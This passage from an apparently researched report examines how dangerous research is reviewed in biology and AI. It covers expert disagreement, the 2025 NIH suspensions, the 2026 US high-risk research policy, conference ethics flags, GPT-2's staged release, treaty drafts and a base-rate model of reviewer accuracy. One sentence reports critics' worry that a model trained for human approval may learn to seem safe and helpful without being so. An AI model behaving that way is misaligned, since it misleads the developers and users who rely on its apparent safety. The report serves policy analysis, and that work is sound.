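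The other explanation is that reviewers missed dangerous work, and Rappert gives reasons to take it seriously. After 2001 the US government spent billions of dollars more on biodefence, much of it on research most likely to cause concern, but reviewers still flagged very little. Many review systems also relied on scientists to report their own projects. Studies have found that few scientists know much about how others could misuse their work, and those who know about the risks have an obvious reason not to report them.

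Reviewers also tended to take the benefits of research for granted but demand evidence for the risks. Such evidence is hard to provide for a single paper, because each one usually adds only a little to what scientists already know. The researchers who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005, for example, were completing a long series of funded and published projects. A reviewer could have questioned the whole programme much earlier, but might have found nothing alarming in any one step.

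Some scientists change their research or withhold details before a reviewer sees the work. In a 2007 survey of members of a large US scientific association, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because they worried about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who worry about bioterrorism were probably more likely to answer. But even if nobody else had changed their research, those respondents would make up between 2% and 3% of everyone contacted. In 2013, researchers who had discovered a new type of botulinum toxin consulted government agencies and withheld its genetic sequence until somebody could develop a treatment. If many scientists do this, journals will receive fewer dangerous papers to flag.

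We can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right. If one in 10,000 of the Nature group's submissions was dangerous, there were about seven, and the 28 flagged papers could have included all of them. If one in 1,000 was dangerous, there were 74, and the reviewers missed at least 46. To find out, someone would have to examine a very large sample of the unflagged papers, which machine screening of preprints is beginning to make practical.

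### Experts judging the same projects

Reviewers who can reliably recognise dangerous research should at least tend to agree about it. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested this in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to judge up to four real projects each from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living things. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers judged each project.

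The four teams had wanted to:

- use insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria
- build proteins from components not normally found in nature
- make a fungus better at killing cockroaches
- produce psilocybin, a hallucinogen, in bacteria so that researchers could study it more cheaply as a treatment

Participants read four to eight pages about a project, similar to what a real review committee might receive. They then answered questions adapted from US government guidance, rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and said which of eight precautions the team should take, ranging from extra training to stopping the project.

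For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores. The experts showed no sign of agreeing with each other more than the students did, though with so few experts, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The results still suggest that experience had not given these reviewers a common standard. The experts were also no more confident in their ratings than the students.

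On average, the experts rated the projects less risky than the students did (2.3 compared with 2.9), and possibly less beneficial. Greene and colleagues suggest that the experts had more experience of promising ideas failing, and so thought the projects less likely to work. If so, the experts took the chance of failure into account, which the machine-learning reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment mostly did not. Greene and colleagues add that a failed project can still be dangerous if it gives somebody else an idea.

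The government's questions didn't seem to change people's minds. Students rated each project once after reading about it and again after working through the questions, and the average barely moved. (The experts rated each project only once, so the questions might have affected them more.)

The experts disagreed most about the field as a whole. When Greene and colleagues asked what percentage of current synthetic biology research could be DURC, the answers ranged from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%. The lowest answer is about 80 times the share of submissions that the Nature group flagged, though synthetic biology isn't typical of all biology. Some experts probably counted any research that somebody could conceivably misuse. Greene and colleagues think that the large majority of projects in the field have little or no potential for misuse. Specialists who read the government's definition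 and give answers this far apart evidently don't agree on what it covers.

They did not agree much about precautions either. Two randomly chosen experts who had judged the same project gave the same answer on 60% of the precautions. The average expert recommended 2.43 of the eight, or about 30%, so two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 58%:

0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58

Agreement was higher (81%) on whether to modify or stop a project, but mainly because few experts wanted to do either.

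The organisers of iGEM had come to regard the cockroach project as a near miss because the team had not addressed the possibility of misuse, and they added new rules on gain-of-function projects the following year. But the experts gave it the lowest average risk rating of the four projects, and none of them would have stopped it. The organisers' opinion doesn't prove that the project was dangerous, and they may have objected more to the team's conduct than to the fungus. Still, people who knew the project well reached quite a different conclusion from people who had read a few pages about it.

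### What a panel of five can miss

Two of the eight experts who judged the insect project wanted to stop it, and one of eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project. Institutions normally leave such decisions to a committee, and US policy requires at least five members. If a quarter of all experts would stop a project, the chance that a random panel of five contains none of them is

(1 − 0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.24

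If one expert in eight would stop a project, there is a 51% chance that the panel includes none of them. A panel that starts out unanimous usually becomes more certain as its members talk, so they are unlikely to raise an objection that none of them had at the start. Greene and colleagues note anecdotal reports that these committees approve nearly everything.

Bigger panels help, but it would take 11 members to reduce the 24% to below 5%. An objector could also be outvoted. If the five members voted as they would have on their own, only about one panel in ten would vote to stop the insect project. Whether the team could continue would then depend partly on which institution it belonged to, although the risk to the public would be the same.

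The 24% figure is rough because it comes from eight people. The true share of experts who would stop the insect project could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%, so the chance that a panel has no objector could be anywhere from 85% to less than 1%. There is also no way to tell whether the objectors were right.

Greene and colleagues give three reasons why real committees might disagree less than their participants did. Committees can pool what their members know, whereas the participants worked alone. Committees can also ask the researchers for more information, and several participants complained that they didn't have enough. Finally, the projects were borderline cases, because the competition's rules exclude the most obviously dangerous work and Greene and colleagues deliberately chose projects that had raised some concern. Leaving out the easy cases makes any group of reviewers look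 less consistent, as it did with grant panels. However, the study reduced four possible answers about each precaution to two, which may have hidden some disagreement.

None of the study's four projects involved an agent or a type of experiment on the US government's lists, so formal review would not have been compulsory. The reviewers had to imagine how each project might lead to harm. Choosing such borderline cases limits how far the findings apply to biology in general, but it makes them more relevant to AI, where most proposals would be borderline in the same sense and reviewers would also have to imagine the possible harms.

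### The suspensions of 2025

In May 2025, a White House executive order told federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced immediate suspensions and gave every grant holder until 30 June to identify any of their own projects that met the definition. The definition covered research that could cause significant harm to society and that sought or achieved at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

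By late July the NIH had suspended more than 40 grants, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist organisation that campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. At least 22 of them were for research on tuberculosis. The group also cited a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which the NIH official Matthew Memoli flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension.

Treatment Action Group considers the tuberculosis suspensions a serious mistake. The NIH had placed 12 of the suspended grants in the category for research that makes an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect. The group says that most of the suspended studies examined how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or survives the immune system, and that some were designed to weaken it. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's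 own experts had judged safe.

In a statement on X, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said it had asked its infectious-disease institute to list projects that could meet the definition. According to the NIH, staff made the list but then "inappropriately" decided for themselves which projects did meet it and removed the others. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to come later under a new policy.

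The two accounts largely agree that staff shortened a list and a senior official restored it. The dispute is about which question the staff should have answered. A study of drug resistance in tuberculosis belongs on the list if the question was whether a project could conceivably fall under the definition, because resistance is one of the seven outcomes. But a specialist might reasonably remove the study if the question was whether it would actually make the bacterium more dangerous. Asking the broader question raises a review's sensitivity but also its false positive rate.

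Scientific organisations thought the NIH had flagged far too much. The American Society for Microbiology wrote in a letter on behalf of 40 of them that the scope was "far broader than intended" and that the NIH had halted tuberculosis experiments that had been standard practice for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025). These organisations represent grant recipients, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the NIH's own specialists seem to have agreed with them about some of the studies. Neither side published an assessment of each project, so outsiders can't work out what share of the flagged projects belonged on the list.

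The pause was called temporary, but more than a year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had rules for carrying out the new policy. A first screen that flags everything suspicious does little harm if somebody quickly sorts out the false alarms, but NIH suspended the projects before the government had decided who would do that.

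### The policy of July 2026

The new rules are in the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They prohibit federal funding for research on a biological agent if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. In outline, the seven are:

- making the agent more harmful
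- undermining immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The 2003 National Academies report also had seven categories, and the new list covers nearly all of them. Biologists have kept the main categories for more than two decades, but they have had much less success agreeing on which projects belong in them.

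The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by people and institutions of concern outside the United States. Other research abroad may go ahead if the funding agency is satisfied with the local oversight.

Projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but don't meet the definition of prohibited research, can receive funding after an outside review. Several people must also sign off.

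| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Lead researcher | Decide before applying whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, attest to this in writing, and keep checking during the work |
| Designated official at the institution | Certify that the application is accurate |
| Institutional committee of at least five | Analyse risks and benefits with the researcher, prepare a plan to reduce the risks, and check at least once a year that the researcher is following it |
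| Funding agency | Check the researcher's answer and look for projects that the institution missed |
| Independent review body | Examine potentially dangerous projects and make a recommendation, normally within 90 days |

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The review body is "independent" in the sense that it is separate from the applicant. The funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it.

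ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the government's office for health preparedness, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". The policy is clearer than before about who is responsible, but not about how much risk triggers a restriction. A project is prohibited if the risk of a listed outcome is "substantial", and needs outside review if relevant experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no number for either phrase. It also assumes that experts generally share an expectation, but Greene and colleagues' experts often disagreed.

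Disagreement may matter more under the new policy. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier US policies relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas this one focuses on the possible consequences of the research. That closes a gap, since unlisted organisms can also be dangerous. But institutions that receive federal life-science funding must now check all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, including borderline projects like the ones in Greene's study.

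Two parts of the policy rely less on foresight. Researchers must immediately halt a project that unexpectedly starts to look like prohibited research and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule suits a case like mousepox, where nothing in the plan was alarming. It still depends on researchers recognising the danger, and the penalties extend to those who fail to recognise it.

The policy also allows, but doesn't require, the review body to audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared harmless each year, chosen at random. These audits could provide the evidence missing from Rappert's counts. Suppose researchers declare 20,000 projects harmless and the auditors examine 5,000 of them. If they find ten that should have gone to review, there are probably about 40 in all. This estimate would measure how many projects auditors and researchers disagree about, not how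 many would have caused harm, but nobody has such an estimate now.

Critics are more worried about harmless projects that the policy might stop. The microbiology society said the policy's broad categories could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does allow the development of essential medical products, and it says reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to treatments and vaccines against its risks. How many useful studies it stops will depend largely on how the agencies interpret "substantial".

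### Forecasting how much AI would help

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if the software designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. Instead, a group drawn from several agencies will monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy does cover plans to make a software-designed agent in a laboratory.

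Whether that is enough depends on uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's success at a harmful task beyond what other tools allow. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems.

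Most of the experts didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, before the institute published the study. Forecasters have made the same kind of error about mathematics and programming scores. A review panel that had consulted these experts would have thought it had at least five years to prepare for what they estimated would be a fivefold increase in risk, but it had no time left to prepare.

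Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, overestimating how many people would succeed with AI. In the trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier, the median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the set of laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet. The group with AI was small, so its true success rate could be from about 1% to 13%, but even the top of that range is less than half the forecast.

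The forecasters may have been more wrong about laboratory work than about AI. The success rate without AI was also very low, which suggests that the tasks were harder for beginners than people imagined. The trial tested novices and models that are now more than a year old, so its results don't show how much today's models would help a trained biologist.

A risk panel could easily make both mistakes on the same project. It might approve the project because it expects dangerous test scores to be years away, then overreact when the scores arrive because it assumes that anyone with the model can now do the laboratory work. The experts' 1.5% estimate in the 2025 study depended on this kind of link between a test score and an epidemic, and the trial is a reason to doubt that the link is simple. Asking the panel to forecast separately when the scores will arrive and what people will then be able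 to do would at least show which forecast its decision depended on.

### What AI reviewers could borrow

A biology proposal normally names the organism, so reviewers can look up whether it infects people, how deadly it is and whether a vaccine exists. They can then compare the plan with a short list of outcomes that most of the field has recognised as worrying since 2003. Even with these advantages, biologists failed to foresee the mousepox result, did not address the risks of the H5N1 experiments until publication, and disagreed about students' projects.

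OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the start of a list of outcomes for AI, but it is one company's policy, and the field has no agreed list. The field has even less that could serve as a list of agents. The same new training method could produce a harmless translation program or a system that breaks into networks, so the method is not dangerous in the way a deadly virus is.

The US government can exempt computational biology partly because it can control a later step. Somebody who designs an organism on a computer still has to make it in a laboratory, and a federally funded researcher who plans to do so comes under the policy. But once developers have trained and released a model that can hack, anyone with access can use that ability straight away, without a laboratory, so a reviewer who lets the research through may not get another chance to intervene.

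AI reviewers have an advantage over biologists because they can test for some dangers more directly. Nobody can ethically find out how well an altered flu virus spreads among people, so the H5N1 researchers used ferrets, and scientists argued about what the results meant. AI developers can measure a model's hacking ability on a simulated network without attacking anyone. A duty to stop and report unexpected results, like the one in the 2026 policy, might therefore work better for AI than for biology if developers ran the right tests during the project.

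The US enforces its rules on dangerous biology research mainly through federal grants, a method that would be harder to copy for AI. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Most universities that do biology depend on federal money, but the companies that train the leading AI models don't, so a similar condition on grants would cover many academic projects and miss the largest training runs.

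A regulator that published a list of prohibited AI methods could also show others which ones are worth trying. Rappert notes that after reviewers or commentators identified a biology experiment as worrying, scientists around the world often did follow-up work, which they justified partly as defence. Repeating such an experiment takes a suitable laboratory and considerable skill, whereas many AI methods take only a few lines of code and rented computers, so more people could act on a published list.

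## How AI research has been reviewed for harm so far

AI has no counterpart to the US rules on dangerous biology research, but some reviewers check AI projects for harm. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013, and the main machine-learning conferences began to ask about harm in 2020. Conference reviewers see a paper only after the research is finished, while a few other panels have read proposals before funding was released. Both groups have looked mainly for unfair or badly collected data, invasions of privacy and obvious misuse. Few have looked for dangerous general capabilities, so their record is better evidence of how review works in practice than of whether anyone can foresee such capabilities.

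### Statements and flags at conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative" (*AI Ethics Statements*, 2021), so researchers had to forecast the effects of their own work. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the resulting statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered subjects such as bias, the environment, labour and privacy.

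The organisers dropped the separate section after a year, saying that authors wanted more guidance. They replaced it with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the paper discusses any potential negative effects on society. Authors can truthfully answer "yes" if their paper mentions any potential harm, even if it isn't the important one.

NeurIPS added ethics guidelines in 2021. That year, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), it accepted several papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. NeurIPS and two other leading conferences, ICML and ICLR, now use impact or ethics statements, checklists, and ethics flags, which are boxes that reviewers tick if they think a paper needs an ethics review.

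ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers, so Nishi and colleagues could track what happened to papers after reviewers flagged them. Reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew. Of the 2,498 papers flagged over the five years, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team found later versions of 446 of these and compared each with the original.

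| What had changed in the part that drew the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 17% had made changes such as adding safety tests, obtaining consent or removing personal identifiers. Some might have done so without a flag, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, so the table may overstate the effect of a flag. It could also understate the effect, because a few authors may have abandoned a project because of a flag, and those projects would be among the 1,411 for which the team found no later version.

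Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. In most of them, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still change their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. A new panel may not notice, because a small panel can easily have no one who shares a concern that few reviewers hold, as with the biology committees.

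The team recommends that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences hold a first ethics review while authors can still change the research. By the time authors submit a full paper, they have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments.

### Reviewing proposals at Stanford

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines research before it begins. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year, when it reviewed proposals seeking funding from an AI institute at the university. Applicants wrote at least a page on the risks to society and what they would do about them. The institute first selected proposals on merit. At least two professors then read each selected proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel came from nine departments, including computer science, philosophy and medicine.

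The institute did not release the money until the review was complete. The panel could recommend against funding a project, but the institute made the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a further response from all six teams that had applied for large grants and from 10 of the 35 that had applied for small ones. In the end it supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. For 26 of the 35 small projects, the professors raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

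Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name something they had changed, and one of those four was considering a new research question that put privacy first. Some participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so a less willing group might have changed less.

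At first, many applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The panel then required them to say how they would reduce it. That makes sense if precautions take little effort, but it means nobody has to estimate the size of the risk. One team proposed AI models for analysing remote-sensing data, such as satellite images, to help with environmental problems. The team argued that the project would add little risk because authoritarian governments could already collect enough data for mass surveillance. The reviewers pointed out that this was an assumption and suggested gathering evidence, but they approved the project without asking for a reply.

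Of the 35 applicants, 10 raised possible misuse in their statements, and the panel raised it in comments on 8 projects. Bernstein and colleagues sorted all the concerns into 14 themes, none of which was specifically about AI systems becoming more capable in general.

Large public funders also ask applicants about the effects of their research. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) discusses the US National Science Foundation, its British counterpart UKRI and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. These funders tended to ask about public benefit, which gave applicants little reason to volunteer possible harms.

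### OpenAI's forecast about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model. Although the model was already finished, this is a rare case in which a developer published a forecast of harm and later reported what it had observed. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways in which people might misuse such a model:

- writing misleading news articles
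- impersonating other people online
- mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it gave no probabilities or dates for the possible harms, and it said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It delayed the full release to give people time to study the risks and prepare for them.

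During those nine months, OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported that some users had discussed misusing GPT-2 and a few had announced plans, but found no sign that anybody had written the code. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, although they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

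Many language researchers had considered it a false alarm from the start. Howard (2019) described their reaction as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. The essay *OpenAI* asked the company to release the model, while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make.

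The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle the argument. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, since even in November it took a lot of human supervision to get consistently convincing messages from it. Withholding the full model may have prevented some misuse, but a determined attacker would not have had to wait until November, because students at Brown University had built and published a similar model before then. Skilled groups may also have misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing.

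OpenAI's forecast had no date, and almost any undated forecast can be defended as early rather than wrong. OpenAI's defenders can point out that it wrote in August 2019 that the problems with large models would grow over time, and that the following year people could barely distinguish GPT-3's fake news articles from real ones. If OpenAI had given, say, a 20% chance that investigators would find a disinformation campaign using GPT-2 within a year, others could have compared that forecast with what happened.

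The forecast also omitted hacking. All four predicted harms involved deceptive or abusive text. Solaiman and colleagues mentioned a tool that used GPT-2 to complete computer code, but they listed it among the benefits. Programming skill now helps AI models break into networks. OpenAI had allowed for uses it couldn't yet anticipate, and nobody could reasonably have expected GPT-2 itself to hack anything. Still, a panel that used OpenAI's list to review later projects would not have been checking for hacking ability.

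Other developers tried similar precautions in 2019. The company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private, and the makers of GROVER, a model that could write fake news, released it in stages. This approach works only if the developer can keep the unreleased model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first let people use a hosted version.

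### Companies judging their own findings

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Leading developers now keep many of their methods secret, but they would have commercial reasons to do so even if the methods were harmless. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer is withholding a method for safety or commercial reasons.

When Anthropic made redactions from METR's November 2026 assessment, it told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This was a forecast about which knowledge would speed up AI progress. The people making the forecast knew the methods well, but their company benefits if its competitors stay behind.

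METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

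A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter on 4 December 2026, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and repeating that it could help other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and described this as a trade-off. The committee's chair replied the same day that this reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

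Byrne's request partly separates the question of what to publish from that of whom to trust. If the danger is that other developers will learn the methods, sharing them with a committee that keeps them secret should pose little risk, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Companies also judge whether their own models are dangerous, sometimes on weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its verdict on the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered poor evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. The verdict may still have been right, and METR agreed with Anthropic's later verdict that the risk from its July models was low. Without METR's access, outsiders would have found it hard to know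 how far to trust either verdict.

### Boards and treaties

Some reformers want AI research to have something like the boards that protect people who take part in experiments. Those boards can stop a study before it starts, but they are not designed to judge its effects on the world. Under US government guidance, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which an AI risk board would have to assess.

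Such a board would presumably decide what is dangerous case by case, as Stanford's panel does. Bernstein and colleagues say it is still an open question how much risk reduction is enough. Most of the researchers they interviewed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, but several wanted it to hold repeated discussions first. Some engineers worried that a veto would stop people from studying the problems that need attention.

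Drug regulators require a company to show in trials that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An AI regulator that worked the same way would refuse permission until the developer had produced enough evidence of safety. It would need to define "enough" but would not have to prove that the system was dangerous.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a milder measure, a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors could publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would end their access. The board would learn about dangers from what early users found, but only after the model had been trained.

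Treaty proposals rely more on fixed rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes limiting the computing power used for AI. Officials can apply such a cap without reading research proposals, but better methods allow developers to build more capable models under the same cap.

In their 2025 treaty draft, Scher and colleagues try to close that gap by restricting research as well. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely. Their draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would prohibit another training run of that size.

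The draft restricts four main kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or getting around the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. It could change the definitions as technology developed. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

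The draft doesn't give numbers for "significantly" or "dramatically", so the division would face the same difficulty as reviewers applying "substantial" in the US biology policy. It would also have to decide which applications are really general methods. Under these rules, an official in 2017 could have justified either allowing the transformer because it was a translation system or restricting it because it was much faster to train.

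The draft partly avoids this problem for the training runs that need approval. Inspectors would check that these runs used only approved methods, for example from a list, so developers could not use a new method in them until somebody had approved it. This would stop some methods that nobody had recognised as dangerous, but it would also delay harmless ones.

Enforcement would be hardest for small projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to work on a different approach to AI unnoticed.

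### Safety research that makes models more capable

The treaty's restrictions extend to post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text. Post-training includes training from human feedback, which began partly as safety research. The article on restricted research exempts particular applications but not safety work, even though Scher and colleagues want the halt to give safety researchers more time. If their rules had applied in 2017, the division would have had to decide whether a method for communicating human goals to AI would also make AI more capable.

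In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The training made models much more useful without making them larger.

Critics of this kind of research argue that it helped turn language models into profitable products. The profits and publicity attracted investment, which paid for larger models and increased competition between developers. Critics also worry that a model trained to win people's approval may learn to seem safe and helpful without being so. If that happens, developers may release it with more confidence than they should.

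Defenders reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to make language models follow instructions and would soon have found this method or a similar one. They also argue that safety researchers need to work with methods that developers will use. In their view, models would still have reached the public without this training, but would have been harder to control and more willing to help with harmful requests.

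Much of the dispute depends on how soon another team would have developed the method. If that would have taken six months, the original work brought both its harms and its safety benefits forward by at most about six months. Defenders who discount the harm because rediscovery was likely must therefore discount the benefit too. The work was worthwhile if six months of extra safety experience was worth more than six months of extra time to prepare for stronger models.

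Reviewers could try to approve safety research only if it improves safety more than capability. The two are hard to separate in research on human feedback, because a model that reliably does what its user wants is both easier to control and more useful. Stanford asks applicants on its form to consider what would happen if a company outside their control copied their work. That would have been a good question to ask about human feedback in 2017, but to answer it well, researchers would have had to predict that a method tested on video games and simulated robots would transform language models.

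### Keeping score

Bernstein and colleagues, like Nishi and colleagues, measured whether researchers changed their plans or papers. Neither group checked whether the harms that reviewers warned about later occurred. OpenAI compared its GPT-2 forecast with events, but only over nine months, and it withheld the full model for nearly all of that time.

One of the medical researchers interviewed at Stanford thought the panel's power should be limited because it isn't accountable for its mistakes. The researcher said a human-subjects board would be in real trouble if it approved too many experiments that later proved harmful, but the Stanford panel would face no such consequences. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that if the panel missed something, it might publish a short statement and reflect on how to do better.

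Some of the records needed for a proper check already exist. Stanford's reviewers gave each project a numerical rating for concern, and the panel planned to ask researchers for annual updates. ICLR's reviews are public, so anyone could look for the harms that reviewers predicted from the 107 papers flagged in 2022. This could reveal false alarms, but finding dangers that every reviewer missed would also require examining a much larger sample of unflagged papers from the same year.

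## What follows when dangerous projects are rare

Nobody has measured how often reviewers are right about which projects are dangerous, but anyone can calculate how well reviewers with a given level of skill would do. If dangerous projects are rare, even skilled reviewers have to flag many harmless ones to catch most of the dangerous ones.

### Ten dangerous proposals in 10,000

Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 proposals, of which 10 would lead to a dangerous general capability. This 0.1% base rate is invented but close to the 0.06% in the earlier example. The reviewers give each proposal a suspicion score and flag every proposal that scores above a threshold, t. The scores of harmless proposals follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of dangerous proposals follow the same curve, shifted up by d standard deviations.

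So d measures the reviewers' skill. At 0 they can't tell the two groups apart. For comparison, the average heights of men and women in the United States are nearly 2 standard deviations apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(t − d)

The reviewers set t at 1.645 so that they flag 5% of the harmless proposals. If d is 1, their sensitivity is 1 − Φ(0.645), or 26%. They flag about 500 harmless proposals and two or three of the 10 dangerous ones, so their precision is about 0.5%. To catch nine of the 10, they have to lower t to −0.28, which is below the average score of a harmless proposal. They then flag about 6,100 harmless proposals.

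| d | Dangerous proposals caught when reviewers flag 5% of harmless ones | Precision | Flags needed to catch 9 of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.25% | 7,830 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.5% | 6,110 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.3% | 2,370 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 9.1 | 1.8% | 440 | 2% |

Flagging at random would take 9,000 flags to catch nine dangerous proposals, so reviewers with a d of 1 need only about a third fewer flags. Even at a d of 3, about 98% of the flagged proposals are harmless.

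The US National Research Council used the same model to assess lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). One example has 10,000 employees of security agencies, 10 of them spies, and assumes a test better than any real polygraph, equivalent to a d of about 1.8. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also implicate about 1,600 innocent people, or 200 for each spy caught. The council warned against taking the exact figures literally because it had chosen the bell curves for convenience, but it thought any credible alternative would give results of the same order of magnitude.

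### How skilled reviewers seem to be

Most of the accuracy figures for AI research come from pairs. If a test pairs a random dangerous proposal with a random harmless one, the share of pairs that a reviewer gets right equals a standard measure called the area under the curve, or AUC, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains. For two normal curves of equal width, *Resolving power* (2023) gives the conversion:

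d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the reverse of Φ. The expert panel that Wen and colleagues tested, at 48.9%, comes out at a d of about 0, and their trained model at about 0.5 on the same pairs and 1.0 on the full test. The NIH scores that Fang and colleagues analysed, with an AUC of 0.54, give 0.14.

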